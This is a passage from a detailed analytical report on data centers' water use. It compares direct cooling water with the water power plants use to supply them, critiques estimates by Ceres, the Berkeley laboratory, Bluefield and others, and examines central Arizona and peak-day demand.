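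The regional figures also conflict with the national total. Indirect use in the 15 regions with the most capacity adds up to about 315 billion litres, but the reported total for all 24 regions is 226 billion. The national total seems more reliable. Setting hydropower's water use to zero lowers it by 97 billion litres. At 8.0 litres per kWh, this implies that dams supply about a tenth of the sites' electricity, which is plausible because 15% of the capacity is in Oregon and Washington. The regional tables seem to use a higher factor for hydropower, as the Grant County figures also suggested, so the ranking of regions is less reliable than the split between direct and indirect use.

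### Trillions of gallons

*Water Behind the Watts* (2026), by Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, gives by far the largest estimate. It covers the water used to generate electricity for data centers in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, which together host about half of the country's data centers. Latitude Media reports the result as 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water in 2024, 12 times the combined use of Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, D.C.

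News coverage has therefore put data centers' indirect water use anywhere from 54 billion to 4 trillion gallons. The lower figure is consumption, but the higher one is withdrawal, as TechRadar's *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* points out, and includes hydropower water that returns to the river at once. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* also calls the higher figure withdrawals, but ESG Dive writes only that data centers "use" the water, so a reader cannot tell that this figure is not comparable to the 211 billion gallons.

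Ceres identified more than 1,400 power plants in the seven states. Only 194 had reported their water use to the federal government, and nobody had independently verified those reports. For the rest, Ceres used water-use factors from the World Resources Institute. It then assigned data centers a share of each state's power-plant water use equal to their share of the state's electricity. Ceres acknowledges that this method is limited because the electricity that reaches a data center may come from several states.

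If the seven states account for half of the 192 TWh that US data centers used in 2024, Ceres' total equals 134 litres of water per kWh. Even if they account for all of it, the figure is 67 litres per kWh. Both figures are too high to be water consumption, and they are also well above the US average for withdrawal, which Li and colleagues put at 43.8 litres per kWh.

The World Resources Institute's factors include turbine flow as withdrawal, which probably explains the excess. A dam with a 100-metre drop passes about 4,100 litres of water through its turbines per kWh. If such dams supplied 2.2% of the electricity, they would raise the average from 44 to 134 litres per kWh. The state figures fit this explanation. Trellis reports that California had the highest water use of the seven states, although Virginia has the largest data center market. California gets much more of its electricity from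 dams than Virginia does.

The table applies four ways of counting to the same 96 TWh, half of the national total for 2024.

| What is counted | Litres per kWh | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, without reservoirs | 1.11 | 28 |
| Consumption, with the Berkeley laboratory's reservoir evaporation | 4.52 | 115 |
| Withdrawal, at the US average | 43.8 | 1,110 |
| Withdrawal, as implied by Ceres | 134 | 3,400 |

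Ceres defends its choice to measure withdrawal by saying that it "reflects the full volume an asset depends on to operate". That is a sensible measure for an investor, but it doesn't justify comparisons with cities. Bloomberg Law compared Ceres' total, 10.4 million acre-feet, with the 8 million that California's towns and cities use in a year. TechRadar objects that the California figure is water delivered to homes and businesses, little of which is likely to return to its source.

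Kirsten James, who directs Ceres' water program, told Latitude Media that the analysis was not a precise science but "at least directionally" shows the scale of the problem. It shows that many power plants that supply data centers depend on large flows of fresh water, but it is a poor measure of how much water data centers remove from rivers.

### Forecasts for 2030

The Berkeley laboratory's latest report does not update the estimate of 211 billion gallons, because Smith and colleagues revised only the electricity estimates. They expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. Generating 649 TWh would consume 2.9 trillion litres (775 billion gallons) of water at the laboratory's earlier figure of 4.52 litres per kWh, or 720 billion litres (190 billion gallons) at 1.11 litres per kWh. Both calculations assume that the grid will consume as much water per kilowatt-hour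 in 2030 as it does today.

Bluefield's forecast is much lower. WaterTech Online reports it as 94 billion gallons of indirect consumption in 2030, and Water Finance & Management as 91 billion. One reason is that Bluefield expects data centers to use 8.9% of US electricity at the end of the decade, whereas Smith and colleagues expect 11.8%. Reducing Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh in proportion gives about 490 TWh. Dividing 94 billion gallons by that amount gives 0.7 litres per kWh, a third less than Bluefield's implied figure for 2025.

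New combined-cycle gas plants could bring the average down that far. But Bluefield also attributes the growth in water use to recommissioned nuclear plants and delayed coal retirements, and both would push the average up. The published summaries don't explain this discrepancy.

Bluefield's headline finding is that 72% of data centers' water consumption will occur off site by 2030. Its current figures, 54 billion gallons off site and less than 20 billion on site, already put the off-site share at 73% or more. Bluefield forecasts that both will grow at a similar rate.

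The same share also appears in coverage of Ceres. TechRadar attributes to Ceres a forecast that power generation will make up 72% of *consumption* in 2030, while Trellis writes that power plants will account for almost three quarters of *withdrawals*. Trellis' version is inconsistent with Ceres' total. If power plants withdraw 3.4 trillion gallons for data centers in seven states, and data centers nationwide take in only a few tens of billions on site, the off-site share of withdrawals is about 99%.

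News outlets also word Ceres' own forecast differently. Latitude Media reports that indirect use could rise *to* between 4 and 8 trillion gallons by 2030, which implies growth of 20% to 120%. ESG Dive reports that it could increase *by* 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons, which implies that the total will at least double and may more than triple.

### A 24-fold spread from published inputs

Masanet tested how far apart two estimates for 2030 could be if each analyst chose only values that others had already used. For WUE, PUE and the water intensity of electricity, he took the lowest and highest US averages in the studies he reviewed. For IT electricity, he used a low and a high scenario from EPRI. The last column of the table shows how much the high total would fall if each input alone were changed to its low value.

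| Input | Low case | High case | Effect on the high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 | −52% |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | −14% |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | −34% |
| Water intensity of electricity (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 | −72% |
| **Total water (billion litres)** | **405** | **9,670** | |

The low case is 295 × (0.22 + 1.04 × 1.11), and the high case is 612 × (2.5 + 1.75 × 7.6), which is 24 times as large. Electricity demand accounts for only a factor of two, although the forecasts of total data center electricity for 2030 that Masanet cites range more widely, from 235 to over 1,000 TWh. The rest comes from assumptions about water and efficiency, mainly the water intensity of electricity.

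The spread is illustrative, and no study predicted either extreme. It is also somewhat exaggerated, because it combines incompatible inputs. Smith and colleagues give EPRI's low and high totals for 2030 as roughly 390 and 800 TWh. The high case multiplies 612 TWh of IT electricity by a PUE of 1.75 to get 1,071 TWh, far above EPRI's high total, while the low case multiplies 295 TWh by 1.04 to get 307 TWh, well below EPRI's low total. If each case keeps to EPRI's total, the low estimate rises to about 500 billion litres, the high estimate falls to about 7,600 billion, and the spread narrows to a factor of 15.

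Most of that remaining factor depends on one old number, 7.6 litres per kWh, which comes from a 2025 forecast by Jha and colleagues. Masanet traced it back to the Berkeley laboratory's 2016 report, then to a 2003 paper by Torcellini and colleagues, and finally to data from 1995–2000. A forecast for 2030 therefore uses power plant data that are 30 to 35 years older.

The grid has changed since then. An Amazon spokesperson told Latitude Media that the water intensity of US power generation has fallen by about 20% in the past decade, and the Berkeley laboratory now uses a national average of 4.35 litres per kWh. But the age of the 7.6 figure is unlikely to be the whole problem. None of the thermoelectric plants in Macknick and colleagues' review had a median above 3.4 litres per kWh, so a national average of 7.6 is hard to reach without attributing a lot of water use to reservoirs.

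The low value, 1.11, is Guidi and Dominici's estimate without hydropower. It describes the 2026 grid, and Masanet used it unchanged for 2030. It is much closer than the high value to what current power plants consume. The high case is better read as a record of published estimates than as a possible outcome.

### What the review found in 31 studies

The 24-fold example is part of a wider review. Masanet collected every study he could find that made an original estimate of data center water use for a city, a state, a country or the world. He had found 31 by mid-September 2026, 90% of them published since 2023. He scored each one on 14 practices, from 1 for weak to 3 for strong.

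The studies did fairly well at stating what they covered, averaging 2.5. The lowest average, 1.2, was the one for hydropower mentioned earlier. The studies scored next lowest, averaging 1.35, on whether their inputs suited the places, years and types of data center in question. For WUE, 80% of the studies either used unsuitable values or gave too little information to tell. The same was true of 76% for PUE and 67% for the water intensity of electricity. Scores did not generally improve over time.

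Many of the inputs come from the same few sources. Of the 27 studies that estimated direct use, ten replaced WUE with litres per kilowatt-hour of *total* electricity, using values that trace back to two estimates from 2016. Ten others used values from a single family of simulations. Only three relied on recent figures from operators or industry directories. Agreement among several studies is therefore weak evidence that a figure is right, because they may all have taken it from the same source.

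For indirect water use, 11 of 27 studies did not disclose a PUE, so readers cannot check whether it matches the WUE those studies used. The power plant data varied widely in age and, in the worst case, may have been 56 years older than the year the study described.

The estimates discussed here received mixed scores. The Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report received full marks for the suitability of its WUE and PUE values, 2 for its water intensities and 1 for hydropower. Guidi and Dominici received 2 for hydropower but 1 for the suitability of all three inputs, partly because they applied the same WUE everywhere. Ceres received 3 for discussing its limitations but 1 for hydropower.

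These scores are the judgments of one person, Masanet, who co-authored the Berkeley report. However, he published the scoring rules and his reasons for each score so that others can check them, and he marked the Berkeley report down on hydropower. An estimate with a low score may still be correct. Often the score is low because readers cannot find out how the analyst made the estimate. If the analyst doesn't disclose how they counted hydropower, the total is unusable, because that choice can change it by a factor of four.

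### The world total

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers worldwide consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, and that this could reach about 1,200 billion by 2030. The Berkeley laboratory's direct and indirect figures for 2023 add up to about 860 billion litres for the United States alone.

The laboratory's US total exceeds the agency's world total, even though the agency includes some embodied water and the laboratory does not, so the two must be counting differently. Reservoirs are again the most likely explanation, but the agency's method is hard to check. Masanet gave its study the lowest score both for disclosing its water intensities and for explaining how it treats hydropower. Replacing the laboratory's 4.52 litres per kWh with 1.11 lowers the US total to about 260 billion litres, a little under half of the agency's world figure,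 which is plausible for the country with the largest data center fleet.

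## Where the water is taken and how much it matters there

In national and world totals, every litre of water counts equally. A litre of treated wastewater that evaporates at a desert nuclear plant adds as much as a litre of drinking water from a town whose pumps are at their limit in August, although losing the drinking water matters more to the people nearby. The power plants that supply a data center can therefore consume more water than its cooling does without doing more harm.

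### Place, season, source and competing users

Some rivers and aquifers have more water to spare than others, as in the Michigan subbasins. Many have the least to spare in hot weather, when households and farms also use more.

The source of the water matters at least as much. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 76% of the water withdrawn by 65 large data centers was drinking water, which a utility has to treat and pump. Power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink. In dry regions, wells can empty an aquifer much faster than rain refills it, so Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, calls groundwater non-renewable in *Groundwater is hidden treasure that must be conserved*.

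The effect on other users also depends on how much of the withdrawn water is returned. Data centers evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, while other customers of public water systems consume about 12% on average. Most of the water a household uses indoors goes down a drain, and a city can treat and reuse it.

Lorenzo Rosa and co-authors mapped 9,347 data centers worldwide for a 2026 study in *Environmental Science & Technology*. About a quarter are in places where water demand exceeds the available supply in at least one month of the year, according to *1 in 4 data centers sits in a water-stressed area* in Tom's Guide. With 3 °C of global warming, the share would rise to about a third, even with no new data centers. For 41% of the sites, the main water users in the surrounding area are cities, and for another 28% they are farms.

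Other counts are higher. S&P Global puts 43% of the world's data centers in areas of high water stress, and Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two thirds of US data centers built or in development since 2022 are in such areas. These figures don't contradict Rosa's, because an area usually counts as highly stressed when people use a large share of its water supply, even if it never runs short.

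All of these studies count data centers rather than measuring how much water they use, so an air-cooled data center in a desert counts as much as one with cooling towers. The counts also leave out the power plants. Latitude Media reports that about two thirds of the power plants in Ceres' seven-state study were in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress.

### Central Arizona's data centers

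Phoenix has a desert climate, a shrinking supply from the Colorado River and, by Ceres' count, 124 data centers built or planned. Sarah Porter and Kathryn Sorensen of Arizona State University studied the region's large water users for the Morrison Institute's *From Copper, Cattle and Cotton to Chips and Cloud Computing* (2026). In *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them*, Porter told Hager that data centers' water use is not currently a problem in central Arizona. Sorensen compared their water use to that of food processors, beverage plants and golf courses.

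They credit the cities for this. Most data centers there connect to a municipal supply, and a city can refuse a customer it cannot serve. Since 2024, anyone who wants 250,000 gallons a day or more from Phoenix has had to apply to the water department, whose director can reject the project, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Arizona data centers drive up water demand*. The Morrison Institute counted ten Arizona water providers with rules for large users by September 2025. The median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample withdraws an average of 121,000 gallons a day, about half of Phoenix's threshold, so many data centers would fall below it unless the city applies it to their day of highest water use.

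Sorensen calls groundwater depletion an existential threat to the Phoenix area and considers city tap water the most sustainable supply for data centers, because the alternative would be wells. According to state data reported by Grist, industrial water use in the Phoenix area has been level for several years even as data centers multiplied, which supports the view that their on-site use is modest so far. This evidence is indirect, because none of the companies Grist asked would give figures for individual sites.

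Ceres' study *Drained by Data* is the main source for the opposing view. It estimates that if developers build every data center planned for the Phoenix area, on-site water use will grow from 385 million to 3.7 billion gallons a year, and the water used to generate the data centers' electricity will grow from 2.9 billion to 14.5 billion.

In Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years*, Porter disputed several parts of the Ceres study. Ceres had said the added demand could supply Scottsdale, a city of more than 240,000 people, for over two years. Porter replied that Scottsdale delivers 32.5 billion gallons a year, so the added 14.5 billion gallons would last about five months. Ceres had used average national household use, which is much too low for a desert city and leaves out its businesses.

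Porter also objected that Ceres ignored the falling water intensity of Arizona's electricity. APS's own figures support this only weakly so far. Its *2025 Corporate Responsibility Report* (2025) puts water consumption at the plants APS owns and operates at 659 gallons per megawatt-hour in 2020 and 646 in 2024 (2.5 and 2.4 litres per kWh), a fall of 2%. Those figures exclude solar power that APS buys from others, so the water intensity of the electricity it sells may have fallen faster. APS also expects more than 90% of the capacity it adds between 2025 and 2028 to be carbon-free. Most of that capacity would need little water if it is solar, wind or batteries.

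Ceres' total is still plausible in scale. In *Comments of Arizona Public Service Company to the Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), a letter to the US Interior Department, the utility reported 4.5 gigawatts of committed new demand. If that demand were constant, it would total about 39 billion kWh a year. Generating that much electricity would consume 8 billion gallons of water at 0.8 litres per kWh, the rate for combined-cycle gas plants with cooling towers, or 17 billion gallons at the regional average of 1.63 litres. Some of the demand comes from mines and chip factories, but the figure also excludes data centers served by Phoenix's other large utility, Salt River Project.

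Porter also objected that Ceres had not compared data centers with other water users. The table makes this comparison in acre-feet, the unit Arizona's water managers use. One acre-foot is 325,851 gallons, or 1,233 cubic metres.

| Central Arizona | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Data centers on site, Ceres' current estimate | 1,200 |
| Their electricity, Ceres' current estimate | 8,900 |
| Data centers on site, all planned sites built | 11,000 |
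| Their electricity, all planned sites built | 44,500 |
| Palo Verde nuclear plant | over 70,000 |
| Deliveries by the city of Scottsdale | 100,000 |
| Farming in the Phoenix area | 580,000 |

If developers built every planned data center, the water used on site and to generate electricity would together equal about a tenth of what farming uses. Grist reports that farming accounts for around 35% of the Phoenix area's water, which implies a regional total of about 1.7 million acre-feet. On-site use would then be about 0.7% of that total, somewhat more than Grist's "less than half a percent", and adding the water used for electricity would bring it to 3.3%. The true share of the region's water would be lower, because some of the power plants are outside the region.

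### What the region's power plants draw on

Palo Verde, west of Phoenix, is the second-largest nuclear plant in the country and the only one not beside a large body of water. It cools its reactors with about 65 million gallons a day of treated wastewater from nearby cities, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Huge nuclear plant in Arizona desert seeking new sources of water* (2022). The facility that treats this water also supplies Redhawk, a nearby gas plant, according to the American Nuclear Society. In a company disclosure, APS (2022) listed recycled water as the main supply at two of its nine plants, Palo Verde and Redhawk.

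Because Palo Verde is so large, wastewater made up about 70% of the water consumed at APS's plants in 2024. The plants also consumed 18,945 acre-feet of surface water and 11,680 acre-feet of groundwater. Groundwater consumption was 29% lower than in 2020. These totals include the Four Corners coal plant in New Mexico, so they cover more than central Arizona.

Wastewater is a better choice than groundwater in a desert, but cities can also use it for irrigation or to refill aquifers, and its price reflects that competition. Palo Verde paid $53 an acre-foot in 2010, and its contract set the price at $300 for 2025. The plant is adding other supplies, including salty water that the City of Goodyear (2026) agreed to deliver through the wastewater pipeline from July 2026.

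The supply of wastewater also depends on the supply of drinking water. APS told the Interior Department that Palo Verde's supply remains tied to Colorado River policy, even though the plant takes no water directly from the river. Grist reports that, in the worst case, federal cuts to the canal that serves central Arizona could remove about a quarter of the region's water. Cities would then have less water to deliver and less wastewater to treat. A data center that evaporates tap water also reduces the wastewater supply, though on a much smaller scale, because that water never reaches the treatment plant.

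Palo Verde uses wastewater, but it already runs close to full output, so gas plants are more likely to supply new data centers in Arizona. The public knows much less about those plants' water, so Palo Verde's use of wastewater doesn't mean that indirect use in the state is harmless.

The Arizona Corporation Commission does not require the utilities it regulates to report water use at their plants. Keriann Conroy of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, tried to compile the figures and told Wyoming Public Media that the public is left with "ballpark estimates". APS publishes company totals voluntarily. The federal government collects data from individual plants, but *The Southwest Water-Energy Nexus* (Ford, 2024), a paper for the conservation group Trout Unlimited, found 2022 figures for only 16 of Arizona's 57 utility plants.

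One of those 16 figures is almost certainly wrong. Ford's table lists the Apache plant as withdrawing 103.7 billion gallons a year, more than four times as much as Palo Verde, though Apache is about a sixth of the size. Even if Apache ran at full output all year, that would be 68 litres per kWh, a rate typical of once-through cooling on a large river. Apache accounts for 85% of Ford's total. Ford's headline comparison is that the 16 plants withdraw enough water for 866,119 homes, but without Apache the figure falls to about 132,000.

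The other entries are more believable. Excluding Apache, the listed gas plants withdrew 11.6 billion gallons in 2022, which equals the increase Ceres projects in water use for data centers' electricity. If gas plants like these supplied all the added electricity, they would need about twice as much water as they do now. The comparison is fair even though the 2022 figure is withdrawal and the Ceres figure is probably consumption, because these plants consume most of what they withdraw. Ford reports that Arizona plants built after 1984 must reuse cooling water at least 15 times. If they drain only a fifteenth of their intake, they consume about 93% of it.

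The harm would depend on which plants those were. Arizona limits groundwater pumping in Active Management Areas, which cover Phoenix and Tucson. The University of Arizona's Water Resources Research Center (2026) says industrial users in these areas must meet conservation requirements, while conservation elsewhere is voluntary. The Gila River gas plant, which Ford places outside these areas, withdrew about 5 billion gallons in 2022, 43% of the total for the listed gas plants. Ford does not give a source for these figures. Grist warns that rural power plants may rely on aquifers, where their wells would compete with those of households and farms that have no other supply.

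The expansion of Redhawk, which news reports often use to illustrate this problem, is a poor example because the plant uses mainly recycled water. APS also describes the new gas capacity as flexible and available on demand, which suggests simple-cycle turbines without a condenser. A new combined-cycle plant with a cooling tower and its own wells would be a much greater concern.

### The hottest day of the year

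The best argument for worrying more about direct use is that a water utility has to build wells, treatment works and mains for the day of highest demand, when a data center can use many times its average. Cooley and Shimabuku report that the ratio of peak to average demand, called the peaking factor, is 3 to 30 for data centers and less than 3 for hospitals.

The physics of evaporation explains most of that range. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site from the first section has a PUE of 1.15 and an average WUE of 0.4. On a day hot enough for it to remove all its heat by evaporation, it consumes about 1.15 × 1.5, or 1.7 litres per kWh of IT electricity. If the servers draw constant power, then

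$$\text{peaking factor} \approx \frac{\text{litres per kWh on the hottest day}}{\text{annual WUE}} = \frac{1.7}{0.4} \approx 4.3$$

A site that evaporates water only in heat waves might have an annual WUE of 0.1. Its use on the hottest day would be the same, so its peaking factor would be 17. Cooling without evaporation for most of the year saves a great deal of water, but the town still has to build a pipe just as large.

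The 100-megawatt site directly consumes 0.25 million gallons of water on an average day and 1.1 million on the hottest day. The power plants that supply it consume about 1.1 million gallons on an average day. Indirect use is about four times direct use over the year, but the two are about equal on the hottest day.

Power plants that run all year have much steadier water demand. The American Nuclear Society says Palo Verde needs 18,000 gallons a minute to replace evaporation in the hottest months. That must be the figure for one of its three reactors, because as a total it would be far below the plant's daily average. All three would then need 78 million gallons a day, only 20% above the average of 65 million. The plant also has reservoirs that can supply it for days.

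Data centers around Washington, D.C., consumed about 4 million gallons of water a day on average in 2025 and about 15 million on the peak day, according to an estimate by the Potomac basin's interstate commission cited in Tom's Guide. About 40% of the facilities in that analysis use only air cooling, so the entire difference between average and peak use comes from the ones that evaporate water.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates the national cost of such peaks. If data centers keep using as much water per unit of computing electricity as in 2024, they will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new public water capacity through 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. The estimated value of the new capacity is around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion with high growth.

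Most of that capacity would sit idle for most of the year. If it were used every day, it could deliver 254 to 530 billion gallons a year, but the same projection puts withdrawals by all US data centers at only 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030. That is 0.6–1.1% of what public systems withdraw, so the problem looks small when measured annually.

The baseline is probably too high, because many new AI sites will use warm-liquid cooling with dry coolers. If water use per kilowatt-hour fell by 10% a year, the estimate would drop to 227 to 604 million gallons a day. But this lower range holds only if peak use falls as fast as annual use. If operators cut annual use by running their cooling towers on fewer days, the peak would hardly change.

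A national total also doesn't show where water is short. The average US water system had only 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity in the latest federal survey, from 2006. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that a 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at peak. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center requested 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". One large site in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when its 8 million gallons a day become available.

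If one power plant runs short of water, others on the same grid can often make up the difference. But a town with too little treatment capacity can rarely bring in water from far away, and expanding its system takes years and costs money. State laws often make large users pay their share, but the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* warns that the cost can fall on residents.

If a town refuses to supply water for cooling, a data center can switch to dry cooling, which uses more electricity. The extra demand comes on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is also close to its limit and power plants need the most water. The choice then depends on whether the local water system or the rivers and aquifers that supply the power plants have more water to spare.

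### Farms, offices and the rest of the power sector

Data centers' water use can look trivial or alarming next to that of other industries, depending on whether the comparison counts water withdrawn or water consumed. Crop irrigation accounts for 43% of US water withdrawals and thermoelectric power plants for 42.5%, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. Data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. If they are assigned the same share of power plants' withdrawals, they account for 1.9% of the national total.

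The share of consumption is much smaller. If the power sector still accounts for 3% of national water consumption, the figure from Averyt and colleagues for 2008, generating electricity for data centers accounts for about 0.13%. That share would reach 0.2–0.4% if data centers used 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028, the range that *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* quotes. Farming consumes many times more in either case, because crops transpire much of the water farmers apply.

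In public water systems, by contrast, data centers are projected to account for 0.6–1.1% of withdrawals in 2030 but 4–7% of consumption, because they return so little of the water they take.

In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, the median data center withdrew 121,000 gallons of water a day, 6.7 times the average of 18,000 for large office buildings, and 91% of the data centers withdrew more than that average. The sample probably overstates the difference for ordinary data centers, because it covers sites run by the biggest technology companies, some of the entries may be whole campuses, and the office figures date from 2012. Industry groups, citing a 2024 study by Virginia's legislature, often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Both claims could be true if Virginia has many small or air-cooled sites.

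A comparison with a single power plant can mislead in the other direction. The Energy and Policy Institute pointed out that Project Blue, a data center proposed in Tucson, was expected to use 870 acre-feet of water a year, nearly eight times as much as the Coolidge gas plant. This shows that a data center can use more water locally than a power plant, but not that Project Blue's direct use would exceed its indirect use. Coolidge is only one of many plants on the grid, and the comparison ignores how much electricity Coolidge generates. After residents protested, the developer committed to cooling without water.

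Present on-site use in Phoenix and national consumption both support the view that the concern is overstated. The comparison with farming is less conclusive, because a city cannot give a data center a farm's water unless someone buys the rights and can deliver it, and farms' heavy use is one reason the region has little to spare. Some large users have paid for new supplies, and Mesa told Grist that these users had provided the city with about 7,800 acre-feet.

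Porter calls the present situation manageable but sees a risk in committing part of a city's supply to a data center, because the city cannot then offer that water to a later employer or to new homes. Water planners in one Virginia county had a similar concern about a data center whose water use may grow from 2 to 8 million gallons a day. According to county records cited in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, the expansion would limit the water available to neighbouring communities and impair their economic development.

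## How the choice of power supply changes indirect water use

At a data center with no evaporative cooling, the power supply determines nearly all of the water use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy and water used to develop language models, describes such a site, where power plants accounted for all the water consumed. It recommends dry cooling and low-water electricity over changing the AI workloads. At sites that use evaporative cooling, the power supply can determine whether direct or indirect water use is larger.

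### One data center with five power supplies

The hypothetical data center from the first section has 100 megawatts of IT equipment, a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 0.4 litres per kWh. It uses about 1 billion kWh of electricity a year and consumes 0.35 million cubic metres of water on site. The table changes only the power supply, using the water intensities given earlier for each technology and assuming that the nuclear, coal and combined-cycle plants have cooling towers. The last two columns show whether on-site or indirect water use is larger at a WUE of 0.4 and at 1.8, the earlier figure for heavy evaporative cooling.

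| Power supply | Water intensity (litres per kWh) | Indirect use (litres per kWh of IT electricity) | Indirect use (million m³ a year) | Larger use at WUE 0.4 | Larger use at WUE 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plant | 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.5 | Indirect | Indirect |
| Existing coal plant kept open | 2.0 | 2.30 | 2.0 | Indirect | Indirect |
| Combined-cycle gas | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | Indirect | Direct |
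| Simple gas turbines on site | 0 | 0 | 0 | Direct | Direct |
| Wind and solar with storage | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Direct | Direct |

At the original WUE, indirect water use ranges from zero to seven times direct use, depending on the power supply. Heavy evaporative cooling raises the water intensity of generation at which the two uses are equal from 0.35 to 1.57 litres per kWh, so indirect use is larger than direct use with coal power but smaller with combined-cycle gas.

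The power supply also affects how much water dry cooling saves. If the site stops evaporating water and its PUE rises to 1.3, total use on nuclear power falls only from 3.28 to 3.25 litres per kWh of IT electricity, because the reactor's cooling tower evaporates almost as much additional water as the site saves. On combined-cycle gas, the total falls by a fifth, from 1.32 to 1.04. On wind and solar, it falls by more than four fifths.

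Ben Townsend of Google told Woody and Chediak that wind, solar and storage projects "have effectively zero water footprint". That is accurate for the projects themselves, but a data center also needs electricity at night and in calm weather, when other plants may have to supply it. If wind, solar and batteries cover 80% of this site's electricity and combined-cycle gas covers the rest, indirect use is about 0.2 litres per kWh of IT electricity, half of direct use. If coal covers the rest, indirect use is about 0.5 litres per kWh and exceeds direct use. The table describes the plants that generate the site's electricity, which may differ from those named in a company's power contracts.

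*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* makes a similar comparison for Google's US sites in 2023, applying the company's average WUE of 1.04 and PUE of 1.10 to each. The assumed water intensity of the local grid is 1.74 litres per kWh in Ashburn, Virginia, 3.21 in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and 11.3 in The Dalles, Oregon. Indirect use is therefore 1.8, 3.4 and 12 times direct use. The Oregon intensity is far above that of any coal, gas or nuclear plant, so it must come mostly from reservoir evaporation, and it would fall sharply if hydropower were assigned zero water use.

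### The Southern Alliance analysis

Morrison and Moore (2026) compared two of these supplies in *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included*, written for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a group that campaigns for solar power and lower carbon emissions from utilities. The 80% figure is for a data center powered entirely by combined-cycle gas plants, and the 215% figure is for one powered entirely by nuclear plants. Both figures assume cooling towers. With gas, indirect water use is therefore still smaller than on-site use.

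Google's data centers consumed 10.5 billion gallons of water on site and used 42.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity, or 248 gallons per megawatt-hour (0.94 litres per kWh). At that rate, a 100-megawatt site running 90% of the time would consume 196 million gallons a year. The power plants supplying it would consume another 155 million gallons if they burned gas, at 197 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 422 million if they were nuclear, at 536.

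The percentages depend heavily on the choice of Google as the baseline, because Google uses more water on site than many of its competitors. The Berkeley laboratory's average WUE of 0.32 for the largest operators, with a PUE of 1.2, comes to about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. Relative to that baseline, gas would add 280% and nuclear 760%. The nuclear rate used here, 2.0 litres per kWh, is also low, since Macknick and colleagues found a range of 2.2 to 3.2 for nuclear plants with cooling towers. At the Michigan average of 671 gallons per megawatt-hour, nuclear power would add 271% to Google's on-site use.

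Both choices make power generation look less important, so there is no sign that the group's interest in renewable energy inflated the result. That interest is easier to see in the group's choice of power supplies. Morrison and Moore mention that some new gas plants use dry cooling, but they leave those plants out of the headline range, where they would add only about 1%. They also criticize the Trump administration for delaying renewable projects. Their figures do support the narrower point that more wind and solar would reduce the water consumed for data centers in the Southeast, where gas and nuclear plants are the main sources of power.

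### Siting, cooling and grid mix in the Cornell-led study

Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues modelled AI servers across the United States from 2024 to 2030 in a much larger study, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (*Nature Sustainability*, November 2025). They used the capacity of an advanced chip-packaging process, which limits production, to estimate how many servers manufacturers can make. Their five scenarios vary how fast that capacity grows, how much power each server draws and how quickly buyers adopt new models.

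Across the scenarios, water consumption ranges from 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year (193 to 297 billion gallons), with 860 million in the middle case. Indirect use makes up 71% of consumption. The annual volumes are averages over the seven years, since the middle case totals 6,020 million cubic metres for the whole period. Use in 2030 would be well above the average because the number of servers keeps growing. The volumes depend on the assumption that 53% of the world's AI servers go to the United States. If that share were 30%, they would fall by 43%.

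The study then tests how far three kinds of change could move the middle case.

| Change | Best case for water | Worst case for water |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies put the servers | −52% | +354% |
| Cooling and efficiency | −32% | +36% |
| Grid mix | −2.5% | +2.0% |
| All three together | −86% | +392% |

The best and worst siting cases put servers in the top or bottom quarter of locations. The cooling and efficiency cases include more outside-air cooling, smaller water losses, wider use of liquid cooling and fewer idle servers. The grid cases assume low or high costs for renewable energy. In the combined best case, siting accounts for 60% of the water saved, cooling and efficiency for 37%, and the grid mix for 3%.

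The tiny effect of the grid mix is consistent with the comparison of five supplies because Xiao and colleagues varied how quickly renewables grow within each state's average mix by 2030, and most of the plants in that mix already exist. Moving a server to another state can change its power supply much more, so a large part of the effect credited to siting comes from the power supply.

The 354% figure is partly an effect of how the model counts hydropower. The combined worst case is about 21 litres per kWh of electricity, including on-site use, while coal, gas and nuclear plants without carbon capture have medians of about 3.1 or less in the Macknick review. Only reservoir evaporation could bring the total so high. Xiao and colleagues name hydropower as the main reason that West Coast and New England sites have low carbon emissions but high water use. As an estimate of how much water a new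 data center adds, 354% is far too high, and some of those locations might rank among the best by that measure.

The saving from cooling looks optimistic for a different reason, which is that the study may overstate direct water use. Its middle case has direct use of about 250 million cubic metres a year for 155 billion kWh of server electricity, a WUE of 1.6 litres per kWh. Xiao and colleagues did not know which cooling systems AI data centers use, so they averaged the best and worst practice in each state. At the Berkeley laboratory's WUE of 0.32, direct use would be about 8% of the total, and even perfect cooling combined with the study's other efficiency gains would save less than a fifth.

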